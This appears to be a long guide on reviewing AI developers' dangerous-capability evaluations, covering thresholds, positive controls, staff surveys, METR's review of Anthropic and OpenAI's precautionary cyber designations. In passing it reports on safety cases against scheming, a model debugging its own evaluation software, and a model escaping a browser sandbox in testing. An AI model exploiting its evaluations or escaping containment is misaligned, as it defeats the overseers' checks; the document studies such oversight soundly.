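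The answers depend on how capable a model the reviewer imagines. If it is spectacularly capable, almost every document seems informative, because somebody would have noticed the capability and written it down. It is better to imagine a model only just above the threshold, which succeeds one time in ten and needs a better tool than the testers gave it. Its scores might look ordinary, but the transcripts of its failed attempts would probably show it getting most of the way before the tool's limits stopped it. This makes those transcripts some of the most useful documents to request.

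Two reviewers can reasonably disagree about what a document would have contained, so each answer of "different" needs a sentence explaining what would have changed. A reviewer who can't write that sentence should change the answer to "same".

### Tracing confidence to tasks

Developers often state their confidence in words that imply a number. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind concluded in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". A reviewer would want to know which stages these are and how often counts as "consistently". DeepMind mentioned open-ended attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, which might have answered both questions, but it shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, which don't measure progress through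 a stage of weapons work.

A file can also give a score without showing the tasks behind it. Reed and colleagues describe a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's report gave the number of questions and their general subject, but no example. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or to plan and solve problems, so they could not tell what a high or low score meant. One sample question, with the dangerous details removed, would have helped a great deal.

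Confidence can be justified without a score. If a model runs on a computer with no network connection, that alone is enough for a developer to be confident that the model won't attack a power company over the internet. So when a reviewer can't trace a phrase to a number, they should ask what the claim is based on and wait for the answer before calling it a substitution.

### Comparing dates

If a developer chooses its threshold after seeing the score, it can always report that the model is below the threshold, whatever the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state whether they defined the meaningful score ranges before or after the run. They also ask which of the tested versions, if any, is identical to the deployed one. If none is, the developer should estimate how much the tested and deployed versions differ in ability.

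The reviewer can plot on a timeline when the developer set each threshold, ran the test and finished the final version of the model, and when each person signed. Anyone who signed before the final version was finished can't have been approving that version. A later signature may be no better evidence of approval if the signatory saw only the earlier version's results.

Comparing the file with the developer's previous ones is also useful. AI Lab Watch found two relevant changes at Anthropic. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company said that models had saturated its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. With Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold on this test, without repeating the warning. Anthropic had also planned to give models ten attempts at each AI research task and count one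 success as a pass, because it expected that a model passing 10% of the time could easily be improved. By June 2025, it was giving them one attempt.

Developers can have good reasons for changes like these. A developer that finds broken tasks after a run ought to remove them, even though this changes the test after the results are in. It should report the scores before and after the correction, so that readers can see which way the change moved the conclusion. A developer could also set a threshold for the virology quiz a year in advance, but that would not make the quiz a useful test.

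### Asking what would have changed the conclusion

If no possible result would have changed a conclusion, the results don't support it. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer for an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting. In it, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be slight evidence that the model has the ability, and would lead to more testing. The developer's main doubt is that about 30% of the questions concern a narrow group of techniques that an attacker probably wouldn't use.

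Reed and colleagues found no such statement in any of the three 2025 reports they examined. They sympathize, because a developer that weighs many kinds of evidence together may be unable to name one decisive score. They propose that it publish examples of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, without committing to act on them.

A developer can pass this check by naming a result that no model is likely to reach. The reviewer should therefore ask whether a model that barely had the capability would have produced the named result. Without a positive control, the reviewer can't be very confident of the answer.

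### Testing the reviewers

A review process can miss faults, and the only way to learn how often is to test it on cases with known answers. A developer could write two dummy files in its usual format and submit them to its own safety committee. One would contain a sound trial with novices. The other would have the same biographies and protocol, but only the virology quiz in place of the trial. If the committee approved both, its approval of a real file would be very weak evidence that the file was sound. The test needs the sound file because a committee that rejected everything would also reject the faulty one.

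*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a related exercise for new review teams. An experienced outsider gives the new team a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, and the new team compares its findings with the earlier ones. The comparison shows whether the new team found what the earlier team did, but it won't reveal a fault that both missed unless the organiser planted the fault and so already knows about it.

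Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for this kind of test. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports with a late draft of their checklist, to see whether they gave similar answers. This was a sensible way to find unclear wording, but it could not have shown how many faults all five would overlook.

A committee that catches five out of five planted files could still have a true detection rate as low as 55%, by the same arithmetic as for positive controls on a model. Planted faults are also likely to be easier to catch than real ones, because somebody has to think of them first. Committee members who suspect a drill will also read more carefully than usual. An outside reviewer can seldom arrange such a trial inside a company, but can still ask how many files the committee has sent back and why, and can try the exercise on the outside team.

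### Wording that deserves a question

Certain phrases tend to appear where a result is missing. They also appear in files with excellent tests, because people simplify when they write summaries.

| Wording in the file | What is missing | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Performance was well below the level of concern." | The threshold | The developer weighed several results together and had no single threshold | The results, and the combination that would have caused concern |
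| "Fourteen experts reviewed the findings." | Their objections | They had none, or the developer fixed the problems before the final draft | The most serious objection and what the developer did about it |
| "We evaluated the model in line with best practice." | The result | The result is in an appendix | The page with the score |
| "The model does not consistently give useful help." | A success rate | Someone counted, and the author left out the figure | How often it did give useful help |
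| "The model is no more capable than its predecessor." | A direct test | The developer tested the predecessor thoroughly | The predecessor's results and anything learned since |

Missing objections are probably the most neglected of these signs. Experts who examine a difficult test usually disagree about something, and the criteria of McCaslin and colleagues include whether a report describes notable disagreements about the results. Hawkins goes further and recommends keeping each challenge to a safety case in the file with its answer, even after the developers have dealt with it. Readers can then see that someone looked for problems, and why the argument took its final form. "Fourteen experts reviewed the findings, and two thought the tasks were too short" is more reassuring than "Fourteen experts reviewed the findings."

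Security is another innocent explanation, and it can apply to any row. A developer may withhold details of a strong test result because the test's questions would help someone make a weapon. In that case, McCaslin and colleagues allow an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, to vouch publicly for those details.

Keeping details about a pathogen secret doesn't justify withholding the rest of an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and removed or changed the criteria they thought too sensitive. The remaining criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the model version and whether the developer set its threshold before the run. A developer that withholds those details should explain what harm disclosing them could do.

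Controlled access should let the trusted reviewer see what a public reader would otherwise need: the tasks or a fair sample of them, the score on each one, a selection of failed attempts, and the threshold with its date. The published statement should specify which of these the reviewer saw, whether the tasks measure the claimed capability, and whether the results support the conclusion. A statement that only reports that "an independent institute has reviewed the evidence" records another review but gives no information about the model. Reed and colleagues suggest that a third party could confirm that secret elicitation methods followed best practice. It would be more useful if the third party also confirmed that the score had stopped rising by the time the developer stopped improving its methods.

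### The Model M file

In the following fictional file, a developer claims that its new Model M "cannot carry out a week of research engineering unaided". Research engineering here means building and running the software for AI experiments. The claim matters because the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can do a week of this work unaided.

The file contains biographies of the 12 people on the evaluation team, three sign-offs, a 60-page protocol and a certificate for the company's AI management system. The results take up two pages. Model M had one attempt at each of 40 tasks and completed two. Each task takes a skilled person six hours or less. The developer ran no positive control. In the summary, the developer writes that the team has 140 years of combined experience and worked "in line with best practice", and that performance was "well below the level of concern".

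Striking out the procedural records removes the biographies, the certificate, the sign-offs and most of the protocol. It leaves the results and the parts of the protocol that describe the tasks, tools and time limits. The file therefore contains a measurement relevant to the claim, but the only support left for the word "cannot" is a test in which the model succeeded twice.

*Supposing the capability.* If Model M could do a week's research engineering, the biographies, protocol and certificate would be the same. The sign-offs would differ only if the scores did, and the scores would differ only if the set-up let a capable model succeed. If the agent software deleted the model's saved files every hour, for example, even a very capable model would fail most of the longer tasks, and the team might attribute this to a lack of ability. A positive control could have exposed the fault.

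The claim "well below the level of concern" rests on a score of 5% on 40 tasks, and a memo in the file puts the level of concern at 50%. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Even the top of that range is far below 50%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The short tasks matter less for this claim than they appear to, even though the longest is only 15% of a 40-hour week. A week of research engineering consists largely of jobs that take a few hours each, so a model that really fails 95% of such jobs is very unlikely to get through the week. Short tasks would have been a serious weakness if Model M had passed most of them and the developer had wanted to claim that it *could* do a week's work.

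The inability claim therefore depends on whether the 38 failures reflect what the model can do. One reason to doubt this is that the model had only one attempt at each task. An engineer with a week can run the code, see that it fails and try again, and a model given a week could do the same. If Model M had a 5% chance of completing each task and its attempts were independent, it would complete about 40% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. If its chance were at the top of the interval, it would complete 84%. Anthropic's old plan for ten attempts assumed that a 10% success rate could easily be improved, and Model M's rate could be 10%.

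Anthropic made a claim with a similar weakness when it said it had shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks. The LessWrong post *new website analyzing ai companies model evals* objected that Anthropic seemed to have drawn out much less than the model's full ability on at least one test.

*Comparing dates.* The documents give this sequence:

- 5 March: the developer saves the version it will test
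- 9 to 13 March: the team runs the 40 tasks
- 18 March: a memo sets the level of concern at 50%
- 20 and 24 March: the head of evaluations and the chief scientist sign
- 16 April: the developer finishes the final version after further training
- 20 April: the safety committee signs

The team knew the score before anyone wrote down the threshold. Two of the three signatories signed before the final version existed. The committee signed afterwards, but according to its minutes it saw only the March results. Nobody has tested the model the developer intends to release.

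*Asking what would have changed the conclusion.* The memo implies that a score above 50% would have changed the conclusion. Because the memo was written after the results, it can't show that the developer would have accepted such a score as evidence of danger. Nobody knows what a model capable of a week's work would score with these tools and a single attempt. If it would score 30%, the 50% threshold is too high to be useful.

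*Testing the reviewers.* The outside reviewer can't plant a file in the committee's papers, but asks about the committee's record and learns that it has approved all 11 files it has received. All 11 may have been sound. The reviewer suggests giving the committee a dummy version of this file with an obvious fault in the agent software, to see whether anyone asks why so many tasks failed.

The checks show a partial substitution. The developer has a relevant result, but offers the team's experience and the three approvals in place of a positive control, repeat attempts and a test of the final version. In Hawkins's terms, these gaps *undercut* the developer's claim because they weaken the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. To *rebut* the claim would take evidence that Model M can do the work, which the checks did not find, so a reviewer who reported that Model M is capable of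 a week's research engineering would also be going beyond the evidence.

The strongest claim this file supports is something like:

> With one attempt per task and the tools listed in our protocol, the 5 March version of Model M completed 2 of 40 research engineering tasks that take people up to six hours. This is some evidence that it could not do a week of such work unaided. We have not checked that our set-up lets a capable model succeed, and we have not tested the final version.

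The developer could publish this immediately. To support a stronger claim, it has to answer some requests, which the reviewer can rank by how much work they take.

| Request | Answer that would strengthen the claim | Answer that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the 38 failures, sorted by cause | The model understood the tools but got the research wrong | Many attempts ended in software faults or ran out of time |
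| The objections people made before each sign-off | Someone questioned the set-up, and the team checked it | Someone questioned the set-up, and nobody checked it |
| The same test on an older model that has completed such tasks elsewhere | It completes about as many as expected | It also fails nearly all of them |
| The same test on the final version | The score is about the same | The score is clearly higher |
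| Ten attempts per task, with several rounds of improved tools and prompts | The score soon levels off | The score rises with every round |

The transcripts already exist, so the developer could send them the same day, and they might change the estimated success rate considerably. If 15 of the 38 failures came from a missing software package, only 25 tasks would have fairly tested the model. Two successes in 25 is a rate of 8%, with an interval from about 1% to 26%. Week-long tasks are expensive to build and can wait unless the score on the shorter tasks rises enough that failure at a week's work no longer seems likely.

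Reviewers can send these requests before finishing a full review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that its reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and spent much of their time reconstructing missing information. It notes that with closer contact, they could have returned the case early, on grounds they had found almost at once, and asked for the missing parts before doing more work. The paper's list of what developers should supply includes representative run logs, examples of failures, the thresholds, and the reasons for choosing them.

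If the 12 engineers designed the tasks, the developer can still put the sentence about their experience beside the task descriptions in Model M's file, because their backgrounds are a reason to think the tasks resemble real work.

### When the review becomes a record

A reviewer who finishes the six checks has a completed checklist, which is a procedural record. "We applied all six checks and found no substitution" describes the reviewer's work. A reviewer could write it after answering all six carelessly, and a developer could then quote it in the next file as outside approval.

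Checklist writers are under some pressure to ask about procedure. To make their checklist resist superficial compliance, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developers made a test, with concrete ones, such as whether it describes the question writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. These questions are better, and reviewers are more likely to agree on the answers, but they are still about people and procedure. Reviewers would find it harder to agree on whether the test measures the danger, which makes that harder to turn into a checklist item. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", provided it gives readers enough information to find this out.

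A hurried reviewer may also tick off a checklist item for a statement as general as "Our tests have limitations." Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 18 acknowledged limitations, but most did so in general terms and did not connect them to particular choices of method.

A file can also pass most of the six checks without containing a measurement that supports its claim. Suppose the developer with the virology quiz sets a threshold of 60% before the run, tests the final version, reports a score of 52% and promises to change its conclusion if a later model scores higher. The dates are in order, the stated confidence can be traced to a score, and the developer has named a result that would change its conclusion. The quiz still doesn't measure help in a laboratory. The reviewer will discover this only by comparing the questions with the claim, or by imagining a model that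 knows little virology but coaches beginners well. Reporting that the file passed five checks out of six would be a mistake, because one failure can leave the claim without support.

A reviewer can avoid repeating the developer's error by applying the same checks to the review. The review should still contain findings about particular results, with reasons that a reader can dispute, after every sentence about the reviewer's qualifications and method is struck out. Reed and colleagues published such reasons. For most tests, two of the three judged each criterion separately and wrote down a reason for every judgement. All three then discussed the differences, settled a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of the judgements. Readers who doubt a judgement can compare its reason with the original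 report, which they could not do if they knew only that two analysts had reached it independently.

Checklists also can't replace knowledge of the field. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case read it and wrote down their doubts before the structured work began. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, those with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance found more problems at this stage. At the end of the project, the team went back to the list and found a few significant doubts that it hadn't pursued but might have with more time. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. A reviewer can guard against losing such doubts by reading the file once without the checks, writing down anything that seems wrong, and returning to those notes before signing the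 review.

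## What to conclude when the measurement is missing

Sometimes nobody has a valid test for a capability, or models score so high on the existing tests that the results no longer rule anything out. The developer still has to decide what to do with the model, and has five honest choices, which it can combine.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only what the tests showed | It is free and immediate | It does not settle which safeguards the model needs |
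| Treat the threshold as reached | The developer is prepared if the model does have the capability | The safeguards may be costly and unnecessary |
| Add a safety margin | An imperfect test stays useful for longer | Someone has to estimate how far the score could mislead |
| Limit deployment while building tests | Mistakes stay smaller, and the developer gains time | It does little about risks inside the company |
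| Rely openly on expert judgement | Experts know things that no test captures | Nobody knows how accurate they are until someone checks |

Whatever else a developer chooses, it should narrow its claim, as in the wording suggested for the fictional Model M, and state when the claim expires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends stating how long a safety case remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind's case assumed were missing, because those abilities also make a model more useful.

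A safety margin means acting at a score below the one that would indicate danger. For example, Anthropic set a deliberately low threshold of 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks. A score below 0.6 would rule out the capability it was worried about, and a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, and Anthropic reported 0.612 for Opus 4.6. The margin worked, since it prompted closer scrutiny before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous. But it couldn't provide the evidence needed for that scrutiny, and Anthropic turned to a survey of its staff.

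Without a valid test, there is no score to apply a margin to. The extra caution, including any allowance for uncertainty that the EU Code requires, then has to take the form of stronger safeguards or tighter limits on deployment.

### When to treat a threshold as reached

Suppose stronger safeguards cost C whether or not the model needs them, and would prevent an expected loss of H if the model has the capability. With a probability p that it does, the safeguards are worth their cost when

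p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should apply them whenever p, the probability that the model has the capability, is above 5%. The developer can therefore be right to treat the model as dangerous even while believing that it probably lacks the capability. To make this decision, the developer needs at least a rough idea of whether p is nearer 1% or 30%. "We cannot rule it out" doesn't provide one, because nobody can rule out anything completely.

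### How OpenAI has used precaution

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the model scored below the expert median of 42%. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, it scored above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused requests, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that the model's errors could set back even people with some experience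 by months.

A developer determined to stay below the threshold could have used this to argue that its model had not crossed it. OpenAI instead reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together take a model across it. This is a good reason for caution, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one may never find a release that seems to cross the threshold. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, which works on biosecurity, praised the decision as a precaution other developers could copy.

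OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats this coding model as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". OpenAI tested its models on expert hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and complete attacks on a simulated network. Failing any of these three tests had been a reason to place earlier models below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all, which OpenAI considered "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. The simulated network, for instance, had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. Passing therefore removed OpenAI's reason for believing that the model lacked the capability, without proving that the model had it.

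OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough for High. On CVE-Bench, the web application test OpenAI uses to assess consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (three at each of 34 challenges). The other tests may have separated the models better, but such a small difference casts some doubt on the earlier decision that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High.

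Readers can easily mistake a precautionary label for a claim of fact. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", alongside the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence. Someone who read only the post would think that OpenAI had established the capability.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

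OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before it collected the missing evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The company based this on expert assessments and preliminary results from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, without waiting for the full evaluation.

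By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to write, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer.

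Those expert-led assessments were measurements because they depended on whether Astra's attacks worked, not on the experts' impressions of the model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated without qualification that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". The stronger wording was justified by new results that OpenAI obtained in the 25 days after its first announcement.

OpenAI also limited deployment, planning to give a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work before extending access to more defenders. Such limits can reduce harm from outside users, but they would do much less about a model that speeds up AI research inside the company, where its users would be the developer's own staff.

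### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic relied more on expert judgement when it had to decide whether its models could automate AI research. A model would reach the threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain levels, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those levels, so the company also surveyed its staff.

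Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes and estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic asked them directly whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job. None believed it had crossed the threshold, though two described it, with significant caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher.

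Anthropic stated a rule for interpreting the answers, which is good practice. It would consider the threshold ruled out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could do the whole job and the median productivity boost was below 3×. But the first condition would still hold if eight of the 18 participants thought so. A developer can hardly claim to have ruled out the threshold if eight experienced users believe the model can replace a researcher.

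For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and this time based its conclusion primarily on the survey and on qualitative impressions of the model. It reported that none of them believed the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future tools. Five had initially answered differently, but after contacting them, Anthropic concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

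The productivity estimates show how much the choice of participants can affect such a survey. The mean boost fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, while the median stayed at 100%. The newer model is unlikely to have been less useful. Anthropic noted that its previous surveys had focused on unusually heavy users.

Records of how staff used Opus 4.6 were more convincing than the survey, because they described what the model actually did rather than what people thought it could do. Anthropic found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold required *full* automation, so repeated failures at routine work are strong evidence that the model had not reached it.

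thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down, and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes". He added that every other company's system was worse.

### What METR found

METR examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It had seen the survey questions and identified several problems.

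| Feature of the survey | METR's concern | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | The answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Offer "<1%", or let people give any percentage |
| The title and introduction mentioned ruling out a higher safety level, and a table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" | The wording could encourage low estimates | Use neutral wording |
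| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | They might feel pressure to lower their estimates | Follow up with everyone |
| There were 16 responses | The sample was small | Ask more people, and describe their access to the model |

METR recommended all of these improvements except wider follow-up. It considered the range of answers a significant problem and the other three minor. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely". Anthropic could then have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though 40% is far above the 5% at which precaution is worthwhile in the earlier example.

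METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

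METR had two larger doubts. Its own trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately, especially for a model they have hardly used. It also doubted that a correct answer about full automation would be enough to judge the risk, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction.

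METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it can support the conclusion but not show that the original decision was well founded.

METR says it does not accept payment for these reviews, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this one. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR intends to limit this kind of control in future. The published criticism suggests that the review was independent, though readers might not have learned of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

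### Making the decision matter less

Anthropic also relied less on the survey. Under its policy at the time, a model that crossed the research threshold needed a certain level of security and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 already had the required security. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report that met the standard for the written argument for every clearly more capable frontier model, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6.

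In practice, this treats the threshold as reached without claiming that the model has the capability. It was a sensible response to weak evidence, because the model's protections no longer depended on the survey being correct. But the system card still contained the inability claim, and the sabotage report did not make the survey better evidence for it.

Later in 2026, Anthropic relied more on comparisons between models. In May, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It made the same kind of comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 in July, and the September card for Opus 5.5 compared that model with an earlier one on novel biological weapons.

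These comparisons can use real test results, and they take less work than a new assessment each time. But a saturated test can't support them, and if a chain of comparisons starts from a model that the developer assessed with a staff survey, every later comparison has the survey's weaknesses too.

### Turning expert judgement into forecasts

A developer could collect and check its experts' predictions as follows:

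1. Write the questions and the rule for interpreting the answers before anyone tries the model.
2. Choose respondents who know the work, including some from outside the company, and let them use the model for a stated time.
3. Collect a probability from each person before they discuss the questions, and keep the original answers if anyone changes their mind.
4. Run the model on the tasks and publish how accurate the forecasts were.

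In an invented example, a developer picks 50 research tasks that each take a person a day. Every respondent estimates the chance that the model will complete each task with a given set of tools. A common way to score the estimates is the *Brier score*, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. The model completes five tasks. Someone who gave every task a 10% chance scores 0.090, and someone who answered 50% throughout scores 0.250.

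The Brier score alone is a poor guide for an inability claim. A third person who gave every task a 2% chance would score 0.096, nearly as good as the first, despite expecting only one success when there were five. Underestimating the model is the dangerous mistake here, so the developer should also report how many successes each person expected.

A good record of forecasting day-long tasks doesn't prove that someone can forecast month-long ones. The developer can therefore repeat the exercise with longer tasks. It can also follow METR's suggestion of tracking other indicators, such as spending on AI research and improvements in the efficiency of AI algorithms.

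Outsiders' opinions need the same care. DeepMind cited "expert consensus" for its premise that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* checked the two sources cited and found that they support only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. A file that cites a consensus should specify who agreed, and to exactly what.

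### The costs of caution

Precaution burdens people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some tasks that seem unrelated to security. If a false alarm delays someone fixing a flaw, attackers have longer to exploit it. These burdens belong in C when a developer decides whether precaution is worthwhile, and leaving them out will make the developer cautious too often.

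Some evidence also suggests that precaution becomes routine. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI repeated its explanation for ChatGPT agent almost word for word. It also extended its safeguards for High cyber capability from GPT-5.3-Codex to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. This may well have been correct, since a model about as capable as one already treated as High should usually get the same treatment. The danger is that the developer stops trying to find out what its models can do. After several releases, the High label may no longer distinguish one model from another, and the developer may have no test ready for the next threshold.

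A developer can guard against this by stating what evidence would confirm or lift the designation and when it will collect that evidence. The reviewer can then check whether it did. OpenAI's new tests of Astra are a good example of a precaution that led to measurement.

Another objection is that insisting on measurement favours whatever is easy to measure, and this is a real risk. Anthropic used 45 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified to check for a lower level of autonomy, with a threshold of 50%. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24, just below the 22.5 needed. If the tests for three of the problems rejected every correct solution, the model's score on the other 42 would have been 50.6%. Anthropic described the 45 as valid problems, so it may already have removed the faulty ones. But an exact score can still be less informative than a researcher's careful account of why the model keeps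 failing when it tries to do her job.

Developers should clearly label which claims rest on poor tests and which rest on expert opinion. Reviewers should not reward a developer for attaching a number to a claim, or penalise one for writing "we have no valid test, and this is our experts' opinion". Otherwise developers will have a reason to keep running poor tests.

Some decisions can't wait for a better test. A company that sees alarming results may need to restrict access the next day, and expert opinion is enough to justify that. It is weaker support for a release, which is harder to undo than a restriction. Haste can also make the tests less reliable. Anthropic disclosed that, partly because of time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could have exploited this, but did not think this had been a significant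 risk with Opus 4.6.

### Wording that keeps the claims apart

A developer can prevent much of the confusion by describing the capability, the decision and the procedure separately. For the invented virology file, it could write:

> We do not know whether this model gives novices meaningful help with laboratory work. It scored 52% on a virology quiz that does not test practical help. We are treating the model as above the threshold and applying the stronger safeguards. We will reconsider when our trial with novices ends in June. Two virologists wrote the quiz. The safety committee read the results and approved this decision on 3 May.

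If the committee's approval turns out to be invalid, the developer has to correct the last paragraph, but what it knows about the model stays the same.

A claim that rests on expert judgement should include the answers and their limits. Using the details METR reported, Anthropic could have described the Opus 4.6 survey like this:

> **Capability:** We asked 16 of our employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five first gave an answer other than "below 50%". After we contacted those five, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and one had not answered directly. We offered no lower option, so these answers do not show that the chance is small. **Decision:** We will publish a risk report, as we would have to if the model had crossed the threshold. **Procedure:** The participants knew that we would use the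 survey to help decide the model's safety level.

The reviewer's conclusion needs the same separation:

> The records show that the developer ran the quiz as described and that the committee approved the decision. We found no adequate evidence that the model is below the threshold. The developer has applied the safeguards required for models above the threshold, so its decision does not depend on the model being below it.

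If the developer had not applied those safeguards, the last sentence would be "The developer's decision depends on a capability claim that its evidence does not support."
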